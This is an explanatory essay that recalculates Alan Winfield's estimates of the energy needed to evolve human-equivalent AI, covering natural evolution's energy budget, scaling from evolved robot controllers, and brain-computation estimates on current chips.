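# Evolving Human-Equivalent AI: What It Would Cost in Computation and Energy

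## Three routes to human-level AI, and the units for comparing their costs

Human-equivalent AI, or human-level AI, would be a machine with roughly the general abilities of an adult human. One proposed way to build it is artificial evolution, which imitates natural selection. A computer generates many candidate designs, tests them, breeds new candidates from the better ones and repeats this for many generations. The approach is attractive because natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how, but the computer has to test every candidate, and each test takes computation and therefore energy.

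In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (July 2014), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield asked how much energy it would take to evolve an AI equal to a human. He suspected that the amount might rule the method out, and he roughly estimated it at about 200 years of the world's energy use. He started from three routes to human-equivalent AI: designing it, reverse-engineering it from the brain, or evolving it.

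### What people must understand, and what they can leave to search

Design in its purest form means writing the program by hand. Engineers would have to understand perception, memory and reasoning well enough to code them, and the computer would do almost no searching. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he did not rule out any of the other paths he listed.

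Reverse engineering relies on a map of the brain rather than a theory of intelligence. Its most literal form, whole brain emulation, simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Researchers need to know which cells connect to which and how each cell responds to its inputs, but not why that arrangement produces thought. Most of the labour goes into measurement and simulation.

Evolution needs neither the theory nor the map, which is why Winfield calls it a "black box approach". People still have to supply a way of encoding candidate designs, a world to test them in, and a test that rewards the right behaviour, and they may not understand the result. In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson described a program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved to sort numbers. It worked well, but its code was a mystery. Jurvetson thought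 that an evolved AI might be as hard to explain as the human brain.

In practice, developers combine the routes. People choose the structure of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, as well as its training text and the measure of error. Gradient descent then finds its billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make.

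That description fits artificial evolution just as well, and Jurvetson counted the training of neural networks among engineers' imitations of evolution. Chalmers listed machine learning as a separate path. When comparing computation and energy, it makes more sense to keep trained networks on the design route, because gradient descent and evolution need such different amounts of computation to make an improvement. Gradient descent calculates from a batch of examples how to change every weight at once to reduce the error. Evolution changes weights at random, then has to run the candidate to find out whether the change helped.

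The evolutionary route also involves design. Winfield notes in his conference paper of the same year, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, that researchers in evolutionary robotics have mostly evolved controllers for robots whose bodies they had already designed.

### The evolutionary loop

Take a toy robot with two light sensors and two wheels. Four numbers fix its behaviour, each setting how strongly one sensor drives one wheel, and the aim is to get the robot to a lamp. The program begins with 100 random sets of four numbers and then goes round a loop:

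1. **Fitness evaluation.** The program puts each set of numbers into a simulated robot, runs it for a minute and records how far from the lamp it stopped.
2. **Selection.** It keeps the twenty best sets and deletes the rest.
3. **Inheritance.** It copies the survivors' numbers until the population is back to 100.
4. **Variation.** While copying, it adds small random changes, and sometimes it takes two numbers from one parent and two from another.

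Suppose a parent with the numbers (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1) stops 40 centimetres short of the lamp. One of its offspring has −0.3 in place of −0.5 and stops 35 centimetres short, so it is more likely to survive the next cull and leave copies, whether or not anyone knows why −0.3 works better. Another offspring drives into a wall and leaves no copies.

Winfield says that evolving a real controller, with perhaps 100 artificial neurons at most, typically takes 1,000 generations of 100 candidates each, or 100,000 fitness evaluations. He writes the total energy as E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate.

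All three factors can grow, but e may grow the most. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the fitness test typically uses the most computation of any part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and cognition. The toy robot shows what it can do within a minute, but a candidate that learns as a child does might show very little until it had been learning for years.

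### Evolution managed it, so why not engineers?

Arguments for expecting human-level AI at all have often relied on evolution. In an early example, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, observed that considerable intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates descend from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net, and birds developed some of their mental abilities in brain regions that mammals lack. He compared this with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

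He went further in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), writing that if nature has evolved a thing, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He also held the reverse, that biology should contain nothing too difficult for our technology to build. This second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because no laboratory in 1978 could build a bacterium from scratch. If "our technology" includes whatever people may invent later, the claim assumes what is in dispute.

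Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI on weak hardware. He put the computers of his day about a million times below the human nervous system in power, and he thought that with enough power even crude designs would work, much as a strong enough engine will get a roof shingle into the air. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a May 1976 reply under the initials JMC (presumably the AI pioneer John McCarthy), argues that even a billion times more processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas then current, and that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. The disagreement matters for artificial evolution because that approach relies more than any other on Moravec's view, using computation in place of ideas.

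Chalmers gave the argument a formal shape:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
- So, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. The second premise is supported by the fact that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers notes some possible objections, such as that evolution might have needed non-mechanical processes, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He still thinks the argument makes a reasonable first case.

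Shulman and Bostrom noticed that people conflate two arguments here. One, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, doesn't depend on a particular method. If blind evolution found human intelligence, the problem was not terribly hard for evolution, so it should not be extremely hard for engineers, who will probably solve it in their own way. Moravec's analogy with flight is an argument of this kind, because people designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. Chalmers's reasoning mostly fits here too, because he leaves open how AI will first arrive.

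The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that we could rerun evolution's search on computers. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. If so, evolutionary algorithms should produce results comparable to some of nature's, including human-level intelligence.

The two arguments have different weak points. The argument from problem difficulty depends on the skill of engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that it risks being circular, because anyone confident enough in programmers' ingenuity could expect AI without mentioning evolution. The argument from rerunning the search depends on how much computation it would take, which people can at least try to estimate. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not a freak result on Earth. The evidence for that is hard to interpret, because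 only planets where intelligence evolved have observers.

An enormous energy bill for artificial evolution would therefore count only against the plan to rerun the search, which is the plan Winfield was criticizing. Engineers might still build human-level AI cheaply by other means. Winfield quotes Chalmers's remark that if artificial evolution did produce an AI, people could probably soon improve the algorithm and go beyond human level. He objects that even with the right algorithm, someone has to pay for the run.

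### Joules and FLOP

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a one-kilowatt heater uses 1,000 joules every second and 3.6 million in an hour. An exajoule (EJ) is 10^18 joules, or about 278 terawatt-hours. The world's solar panels generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little under 10 EJ, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in its *Global Energy Review 2026*.

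Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for scientific work. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The two differ as distance differs from speed, and confusing them can throw an estimate off by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The spellings are easy to confuse because Shulman and Bostrom write "FLOPS" for the rate, while Carlsmith writes "FLOPs" for the plural of the operation.

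We measure the computation needed to run a system as a rate, and the computation used to make it as a total. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. We therefore can't work out how much computation it would take to find the right program just from knowing how fast a computer must be to match a brain.

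### Four reference values

**World energy use.** Winfield used 539 EJ for 2010. The latest annual review from the Energy Institute, an industry body, puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 above 600 EJ, up 1.7 per cent, as the review's co-author reports in Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The IEA estimates that demand grew a little more slowly, by 1.3 per cent or 8 EJ, which implies a similar total. Statisticians count primary energy in more than one way, so the difference between 539 and 600 EJ is only a rough guide to growth.

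**The brain's power.** An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, about a fifth of what the resting body uses. Over thirty years, which is close to a billion seconds, it uses 2 × 10^10 joules, or just over 5,000 kilowatt-hours. All eight billion human brains use about 5 EJ a year, less than one per cent of the energy people use for everything else.

**The brain's computation.** This is the least certain of the four numbers. Carlsmith, writing for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most estimates how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks, and it gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

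If every person on Earth did one sum per second without a break, 10^15 sums would take them about a day and a half. The figure is an estimate of what would suffice given the right software, not a count of anything the brain does. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. Carlsmith says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He noted that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, so by his estimate speed was no longer the obstacle.

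**The efficiency of an AI chip.** Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for a maximum of 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The B200, announced in 2024, gets a little over 2 × 10^12. These are peak ratings. In real use, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and cooling takes extra energy, so 10^12 FLOP per joule is a fair round figure.

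Dividing the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by its 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about fifty times the chip's 10^12. This advantage depends on the estimate of the brain's computation, which is uncertain. A machine with the chip's efficiency would need one kilowatt to match the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, 100 kilowatts at the top of his range, and 10 watts at the bottom, which is half of what the brain uses.

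The same conversion gives the energy needed for a search. One exajoule can power about 10^30 FLOP, and a year of the world's energy about 6 × 10^32. If testing one candidate meant running it through twenty years of life, at whatever speed the computer could manage, each test would take about 6 × 10^11 joules on the central estimate, not counting the energy needed to simulate a world around it. A year of the world's energy would then be enough for about a billion tests, ten thousand times as many as in Winfield's robot example. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same energy would be enough for ten million.

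## The energy that natural evolution used

One way to guess how much energy it would take to rerun evolution's search is to estimate how much the original used. Winfield did this before he turned to computers, because he wanted a figure to set against the optimism of AI researchers. He estimated that human evolution took about 8,000 EJ counting only our direct ancestors, or up to 5.7 × 10^12 EJ counting all life. He didn't claim that artificial evolution would need the same amount, and his projection of 200 years of world energy use comes from a separate calculation.

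The human economy used about 600 EJ of energy in 2025. At that rate, the smaller amount would last thirteen years and the larger more than nine billion years, about twice the age of the Earth.

### Everything that life has captured from the Sun

Almost every organism lives on energy from sunlight, by photosynthesising or by eating something that did. The total energy that photosynthesis has ever captured should therefore be an upper limit on the energy that evolution used.

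Winfield took the present rate as 3,000 EJ a year. Plants had spread widely over the land by the Devonian period, whose midpoint was about 390 million years ago, so he applied the full rate from then on:

3,000 EJ × 390 million years ≈ 1.17 × 10^12 EJ

Before that he counted only the sea. Field and colleagues (1998) had shown that sea and land now contribute about equally, so he halved the rate and ran it for the three billion years before land plants:

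1,500 EJ × 3 billion years = 4.5 × 10^12 EJ

The sum is about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. Almost four-fifths of it comes from the time before land plants, and for most of that time all life was microscopic.

He called this an upper bound because some of the captured energy, such as the part now underground as oil and gas, never powered evolution. He also ignored geothermal energy, which feeds some microbes, because he thought its share was probably very small.

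The 3,000 EJ itself has a bigger omission. It leaves out the energy that plants and algae spent on themselves, even though they were evolving too. Biologists distinguish gross primary production, all the carbon that photosynthesis fixes, from net primary production, what remains after plants have burned some of it to stay alive. According to *Net land-atmosphere flows of biogenic carbon related to bioenergy*, other organisms eat the net part, wildfires burn it, or it builds up in living things and soil. Winfield's rate comes from *Energy conversion by photosynthetic organisms*, a chapter in a bulletin of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which doesn't specify which kind of production it means. But the rate is close to the one for net production in BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units*, an entry in a database of biological measurements. That entry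 gives 0.21 watts per square metre, or about 3,400 EJ a year over the whole planet, so Winfield's ceiling appears to count only net production.

Newer work allows a check on the total. In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, the geologist Crockford describes how he and his colleagues compiled earlier estimates of ancient production, some of them based on oxygen isotopes in old salt deposits. They concluded that living things have taken up about 100 quintillion (10^20) tons of carbon since life began. Photosynthesis stores about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon fixed, according to BioNumbers' *Average energy stored per carbon fixed in photosynthetic organisms*. Multiplying the two gives 3.9 × 10^12 EJ, about two-thirds of Winfield's figure.

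Crockford's and Winfield's estimates are close because two differences between them roughly cancel. Crockford's count includes the energy plants use themselves, and his figure for today, 200 billion tons of carbon a year, converts to 7,800 EJ, more than twice Winfield's rate. But Winfield assumed far too much production in the distant past.

How much too much is hard to say. Planavsky, Fakhraee and colleagues (2022), in *On Carbon Burial and Net Primary Production Through Earth's History*, started from how much organic carbon ended up buried in the sea floor. They then modelled what share of marine production gets buried at different oxygen levels, and divided the first number by the second. Microbes break down dead matter more slowly where oxygen is scarce, so more of it reaches the sediment, and a given amount of burial then points to a smaller living ocean. Converted to energy at BioNumbers'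 rate, their average estimates for the sea are:

- about 2 EJ a year in the Archean, which ended 2.5 billion years ago
- about 600 EJ a year around the Great Oxidation, when oxygen first built up in the air
- about 40 EJ a year in the middle of the Proterozoic, the long era that followed
- about 2,300 EJ a year over the past 540 million years

Winfield assumed 1,500 EJ a year throughout. Even if the burst of production around the Great Oxidation lasted half a billion years, a generous assumption, these rates reduce his estimate for three billion years of ocean life from 4.5 × 10^12 EJ to about 0.7 × 10^12 EJ, and his total upper bound to about a third of the published figure.

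These estimates are very uncertain, though. The standard deviation is twice the average for the Great Oxidation and nearly equal to it for the past 540 million years. Planavsky and colleagues also left out microbes that live on iron rather than on water and sunlight alone, and say that these could have formed a massive biosphere of their own. In *Triple oxygen isotope evidence for limited mid-Proterozoic primary productivity*, Crockford, Hayles and colleagues found that the whole planet's gross production in the mid-Proterozoic was 6 to 41 per cent of its level before human influence. In the burial model, the sea's net production at that time was under 2 per cent of its later average. The two quantities are slightly different, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Land may also add something to the total, since Planavsky et al. (2021) argue that it was already an important site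 of production before plants arrived.

Even the starting date is uncertain. Winfield starts counting nearly 3.4 billion years ago, with photosynthesis by cyanobacteria. Canfield, in *Carbon cycle evolution before and after*, considers that cyanobacteria may have appeared only late in the Archean. In that case, earlier microbes would have depended on scarcer ingredients such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, and the biosphere would probably have been far less active.

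None of this matters much for Winfield's purpose, since an upper bound of a few trillion exajoules is still accurate enough. If production had run at today's gross rate since the first cells appeared 3.8 billion years ago, the total would be 3 × 10^13 EJ, about five times his figure. The burial model gives a third of that total.

### The ancestors alone

For the lower bound, Winfield worked backwards from humans. In *The Ancestor's Tale* (2004), the biologist Richard Dawkins traced our ancestry through 39 "concestors", each the last common ancestor we share with some other branch of life. Winfield grouped this path into seven stages, from hominids back to single cells. For each stage, he estimated how much energy one individual used in a day, how old it was when it reproduced, and how many individuals were alive at once.

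A hominid used 8,500 kilojoules a day and reproduced at fifteen, by which time it had used 46,537,500 kilojoules. The hominid stage lasted six million years, or 400,000 generations, and Winfield assumed 1,000 individuals in each. The total is 1.86 × 10^16 kilojoules, or 18.6 exajoules (1 EJ = 10^15 kilojoules).

The paper gives 186. The figures in all the other rows are also ten times too high, apparently because of a single error in converting kilojoules to exajoules. The figures in the right-hand column below are recalculated from Winfield's inputs; he did not publish them.

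| Ancestral stage | Energy per individual (kJ a day) | Age at reproduction (years) | Generations | Population | Printed total (EJ) | Recalculated total (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 8,500 | 15 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primate | 4,000 | 5 | 4 million | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammal | 1,000 | 0.2 | 750 million | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrate | 100 | 1 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
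| Sea vertebrate | 100 | 1 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organism | 10 | 1 | 100 million | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organism | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 1.1 trillion | 100 million | 109 | 11 |
| **Sum** | | | | | **about 7,900** | **about 790** |

So the lower bound should be about 790 EJ, which the world now uses in about sixteen months. Winfield repeated the figure of 8,000 in a later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*.

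The age at reproduction does not affect the total energy. If hominids had reproduced at thirty instead of fifteen, each would have used twice as much energy before reproducing, but there would have been half as many generations. Each row is the population times the energy one individual uses in a day times the number of days. The age does affect how much selection took place, because each generation is another round of selection. A population of mice and a population of elephants could use the same energy over a million years, but the mice would go through far more rounds. Energy is therefore a poor measure of how much searching evolution did.

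Mammals account for about 70 per cent of the corrected sum, but their row combines the energy use of an animal about the size of a cat (1,000 kilojoules a day) with a reproductive age closer to that of a mouse (ten weeks). A mouse needs roughly 50 kilojoules a day. Using that value reduces the mammal stage to 27 EJ and the whole lower bound to about 270 EJ.

The single-celled row is even stranger, because its figure fits an organism about a billion times heavier than a typical bacterium. The row gives 0.0001 kilojoules a day, the same as the 0.004 joules an hour that Winfield gives elsewhere in the paper for an organism weighing one milligram. That rate is reasonable for a milligram of living matter. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler et al., 2023) found a typical resting rate of 0.012 watts per gram of carbon across a large collection of species, mostly animals,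 which gives almost exactly the same number if a tenth of the organism is carbon. For typical bacteria using energy at the same rate for their weight, three billion years of evolution would take about 3,000 kilowatt-hours, less than one human brain uses in thirty years.

The problem with Winfield's estimate is its population sizes, which he admits are little more than guesses. He reasoned that a population must be large enough to be genetically diverse but small enough to form one breeding group. This makes some sense for apes but little for bacteria, which drift across oceans and pick up genes from unrelated species. A litre of seawater usually holds more cells than the 100 million he assumed. His figures imply about 10^20 single-celled ancestors in all, whereas Crockford estimates that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived.

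### How much of the biosphere did human evolution need?

The upper bound is about seven billion times the corrected lower bound, compared with about 700 million times the printed one. Better population figures would narrow the gap a little. If every population in the table were a thousand times larger, the sum would be 790,000 EJ, and the upper bound would still be about seven million times greater.

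Leaving out the early microbes doesn't close much of the gap either. In the table, our multi-celled ancestors account for 676 million years. Over that time alone, Winfield's rates of photosynthesis add up to about 1.6 × 10^12 EJ, more than a quarter of his full upper bound. The gap comes mostly from the choice of which species to count.

Winfield's lower bound of 790 EJ counts only the line of descent that led to humans, leaving out the energy used by other branches after they split off. He thought this was uncontroversial for lungfish, starfish and sea urchins. He was less comfortable leaving out insects after 570 million years ago and plants after 900 million years ago, because people and many of their ancestors depended on both for food, and flowering plants depended on insects to pollinate them.

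Producing the ancestors' food also took energy. As a rough rule, only about a tenth of the energy at one level of a food chain reaches the next, so supporting plant-eating ancestors would multiply the energy required by about ten, and supporting meat-eaters by about a hundred. The total would then be between 8,000 and 80,000 EJ. The upper bound is still about seventy million times larger than 80,000 EJ.

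The energy needed for humans to appear can also be expressed as a share of all that captured sunlight. The corrected lower bound is one joule in seven billion. If the true share was one in a million, natural evolution needed 5.7 million EJ, or more than nine thousand years of the world's present energy use. If it was one in a hundred, evolution needed about 95 million years' worth. Fossil and isotope measurements can't show which share is right, because all of these shares fit the same history of life. The right share depends on what would have happened if some of that life had been missing.

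Winfield thought we cannot know the share. Species evolve in response to one another. When a predator gets faster, selection favours prey that notice it sooner, which in turn favours stealthier predators. Organisms also change their surroundings, and so change the selection acting on everything else that lives there, which biologists call niche construction. Winfield doubted that anyone could work out which species and niches had mattered to our evolution.

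He is probably right that nobody will find the exact share, but some parts of the biosphere look easier to leave out than others. Cyanobacteria supplied the oxygen that animals breathe, but a computer simulation of evolution could set the oxygen level directly. It could also provide food without simulating much of the plankton and vegetation that did nothing for our ancestors except feed them or their prey. These organisms account for a great deal of the energy in the upper bound, which is a good reason to think that a repeat would need far less than 10^12 EJ.

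Organisms that changed along with our ancestors, such as their predators, prey, parasites and rivals, are harder to replace. A fixed stand-in for a predator stops being a challenge once the prey have learned to avoid it. Some plants are also in this group, since many trees evolved fruit that attracts the animals that spread their seeds. Each of these species needs its own population, evolving over generations and using energy that the lower bound leaves out.

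In his later essay, Winfield called both bounds "very crude estimates" but still thought them worthwhile because they force people to think about how much energy co-evolution takes. He expected that artificial evolution would also need many kinds of creature evolving together, in which case the energy needed to evolve one intelligent species has to include the energy used to evolve the others.

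## From one evolved robot controller to a human-equivalent AI

Winfield's second starting point was evolved robot controllers. People had been evolving them on computers for more than twenty years, and the energy those computers use is easy to estimate. In his formula E = gpe, e is the energy it takes to simulate and test one individual. Nobody can measure e for a human-equivalent AI, so Winfield worked it out for a simple robot and scaled it up.

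### A ten-hour run on a workstation

Winfield's example is a typical run of 1,000 generations of 100 individuals, which evolves a robot controller with perhaps 100 artificial neurons. The run takes place in a simulation that models physics and the robot's sensors and motors. Winfield reckoned that a workstation could finish it in 10 hours and would use about 9,000 kilojoules. That is a steady 250 watts for 10 hours, or roughly the energy in a person's food for one day.

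Each of the 100,000 tests therefore takes 0.36 seconds of computer time and 90 joules, which is the value of e.

The paper never mentions the 90 joules. It gives each simulated robot's energy use as "about 9J/hr", some 2,000 times the 0.004 joules an hour used by the paper's one-milligram organism. The 9 apparently comes from dividing 90 joules by the ten hours that the whole run lasts. But each robot occupies the computer for only about a third of a second, during which the computer draws 250 watts, or 900,000 joules an hour.

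We could also divide the energy by the time that passes for the robot. If a test covers one minute of the robot's life, the energy use is 90 joules a minute, or 5,400 joules an hour, which is more than a million times what the milligram organism uses. Each test would have to cover ten hours of the robot's life to get 9 joules an hour.

The mistake doesn't affect the 200-year figure, but Winfield reused the number in his later essay as the energy needed to simulate the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. He compared it with 0.004 joules an hour for the real worm, although a worm weighs hundreds of times less than a milligram.

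### Scaling up by synapses

To get from the robot to a human, Winfield drew an analogy with Kleiber's law in biology. Under this law, an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of 0.75. He suggested that simulated creatures might follow a similar line, with neural complexity in place of mass and e in place of energy use.

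He measured complexity mainly by synapses, the connections between neurons, because each one takes computation. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses, and he treated the robot's controller as roughly comparable. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 times as many as the worm, which he rounded to a factor of 10^10 to 10^12.

The paper gives no total. In his blog post, Winfield put e for a human-equivalent individual at around 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 EJ. He then multiplied by a million to allow for population size, the number of generations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and failed runs, which gives 100,000 EJ. The world used 539 EJ in 2010, so this is 186 years of energy use at that rate, which he rounded to 200. At the 2025 rate, it is about 165 years.

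Kleiber's line fits measurements from a great many species. Winfield had, as he admitted, only one or two points, both at the very bottom of his scale, and one point doesn't fix a slope. The slope matters enormously when the line has to stretch across ten orders of magnitude. Here is what happens to the cost of a million tests if we start from 90 joules, take the lower count of human synapses, and vary only the slope:

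| Slope | Energy per test (joules) | A million tests (EJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (as in Kleiber's law) | 5 × 10^9 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 7 × 10^14 | 700 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 250,000 |

Every extra 0.1 on the slope multiplies the estimate by about eleven. A slope of 1 means that the resources needed per synapse stay the same however large the brain. Winfield expected a slope above 1 because more complex creatures need longer tests. In the later essay, he added that the slope would depend on how faithful the simulation is. He thought, from long experience of writing simulators, that each extra one per cent of fidelity increases the resources needed by far more than one per cent.

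There is also a reason to expect less than 1. Most of the computation in the robot run probably went to simulating physics. Updating 5,000 connections a hundred times a second for a simulated minute takes about 60 million operations, and a 2014 workstation could do several billion in 0.36 seconds. The neural network may therefore account for only a per cent or two of the 90 joules. A human-equivalent robot would still have one body, and simulating its physics would not take ten billion times as much computation.

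### Counting the tests twice

Winfield doesn't show how he arrived at 10^14 kilojoules, so we can only infer his method from his other numbers. Scaling the 90 joules by his factor of 10^10 to 10^12 gives between 9 × 10^11 and 9 × 10^13 joules for one individual. His figure is 10^17 joules, about a thousand times the top of that range. But scaling the energy of the whole robot run, 9,000 kilojoules, by 10^10 gives 9 × 10^13 kilojoules, which is close to his figure.

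The chart in his paper fits this explanation. Its axis for e starts at 1,000 kilojoules, so a 9,000-kilojoule run would appear near the bottom, but a 90-joule test would be about 11,000 times too small to appear.

If this is what happened, the 0.1 EJ already includes 1,000 generations of 100 individuals, and multiplying by a million counts population and generations twice. If we start from 90 joules, the same method gives 0.9 to 90 EJ for a million tests. The world uses that much energy in between half a day and eight weeks.

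He might instead have multiplied the top of his range, 10^12, by about a thousand to account for longer tests. That would be plausible, since a person takes about two thousand times as long to grow up as *C. elegans*, which matures in about three days. But he doesn't mention any such factor, and it wouldn't explain the chart.

The figure of a million tests, by contrast, is too low, and Winfield himself calls it very optimistic. The robot run needed 100,000 tests to evolve 100 neurons, so a million leaves only a factor of ten for everything that would be harder about evolving a human-level mind. Evolving two species and making five attempts would use up that factor without adding any generations. At the corrected energy per test, 100,000 EJ would power between one billion and 110 billion tests, which hardly seems excessive for evolving a mind. Winfield's estimate of 200 years may therefore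 not be far too high, even though he counted something twice to reach it.

### A thirty-year life on current chips

We can also estimate e without the robot. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a thirty-year life (about 10^9 seconds) would take 10^24 FLOP. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that would use 10^12 joules.

The newest hardware makes little difference. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a peak of 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The rating is almost nine times higher in 4-bit arithmetic, but that may not be precise enough for the simulated brain. Energy efficiency has been rising by roughly 40 per cent a year, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI. If that continued, the same search would use a tenth as much energy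 in about seven years.

A million thirty-year lives would therefore use about 1 EJ, or 278 terawatt-hours. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, and their demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At the 2025 rate, 1 EJ would power all of them for about seven months.

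This falls within the corrected range of 0.9 to 90 EJ, but the agreement is partly luck. Scaling by synapses accounts for a larger brain but not a longer test. If the robot's test covered one minute, the scaled-up figure of 9 × 10^11 joules is the energy for one minute of a human-sized brain. Current chips would use about 60,000 joules for that minute, 15 million times less. Thirty years contains about 16 million minutes, so overestimating the energy per minute almost exactly offsets counting only one minute instead of 30 years.

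A million lives is also very few by the standards of natural evolution. The hominid stage alone in Winfield's table of human ancestors comes to 400 million lives of fifteen years each. Here is the cost of simulating them all, with the lower and upper ends of Carlsmith's plausible range for comparison:

| | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thirty-year life | 10^10 J | 10^12 J | 10^14 J |
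| A million thirty-year lives | 0.01 EJ | 1 EJ | 100 EJ |
| 400 million hominid lives of fifteen years | 1.9 EJ | 190 EJ | 19,000 EJ |

The central estimate of 190 EJ is nearly four months of the world's energy use. It is about ten times what the hominids used, because a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw a kilowatt, while a hominid's whole body used about 100 watts.

The estimate is too high in one respect, because it gives every simulated hominid a modern brain, although the earliest had brains about a third of the size. Other assumptions make it too low. The search begins with an ape, which somebody would first have to design or evolve. Geneticists also usually put the long-term breeding population of our ancestors nearer 10,000 than Winfield's 1,000, which would raise the total to 1,900 EJ, or about three years of world energy use.

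The estimate of the brain's computation could be off by more than any of these. Carlsmith thought 10^21 FLOP/s was unlikely to be too low. At that rate, each thirty-year life would use an exajoule, and a million of them would use ten times Winfield's total.

In his later essay, Winfield proposed a minimum for e, based on his conjecture that simulating a complex system, such as a person, always takes more energy than the system itself uses. A human body uses about 9,000 kilojoules a day, or 10^11 joules in thirty years, so if he is right, a million simulated lives would need at least 0.1 EJ. The central estimate is above this minimum, but the lowest estimate in the table is a tenth of it.

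His example was the 2016 match in which AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He says that Lee burned about 170 Calories in two hours and that the machine used around 50,000 times more energy. But a year later AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine with four specialised chips, could beat the version that had beaten Lee. Software can do the same mental work without imitating the body or even the brain, so the conjecture doesn't set a firm minimum for AI, even if it holds for full simulations.

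Time may be as serious a constraint as energy, because each generation has to finish before the next can start. If the million lives were divided into 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates, the run would take 30,000 years at the speed of real life. To finish in ten years, the computers would have to simulate each thirty-year life in under four days, about 3,000 times faster than real time, and they would draw about 3.2 gigawatts throughout. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the run would use about a tenth of that capacity for a decade. It is unclear whether anyone could make a single simulated brain run that fast, because its parts would also have to exchange signals 3,000 times faster.

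### Longer tests, failed runs and whole ecosystems

Winfield knew that his scaling was crude, and he thought the real cost would be much higher. He gave three reasons.

Fitness tests take longer as creatures become more complex. Winfield expected a human-equivalent AI to need some years of development to learn, as toddlers do, that blocks can be stacked or stood on. The thirty-year lives in the estimate already allow for this. But one life might not be a fair test, because a promising candidate could do badly after a poor upbringing. Giving each candidate ten different upbringings would multiply the total by ten.

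Researchers could also save energy by ending unpromising tests early. If they stopped nine in ten candidates at age two and raised the rest to thirty, the average life would last under five years and total energy use would fall to about a sixth. This only works if ability shows early. It would work poorly for a species with a long, helpless childhood, because the candidates that look slowest at two may be the ones worth keeping.

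The next reason is that many runs would never produce anything clever. Winfield thought that the whole process would almost certainly have to start again from scratch many times. If one run in ten succeeded, researchers would need ten runs on average, and the million lives would become ten million. If one in a thousand did, the energy needed would rise from 1 EJ to 1,000 EJ. Nobody knows the success rate, because no run has come anywhere near success. Starting from scratch is probably too pessimistic, though, because a program can save its population at intervals and researchers could resume from the last promising one.

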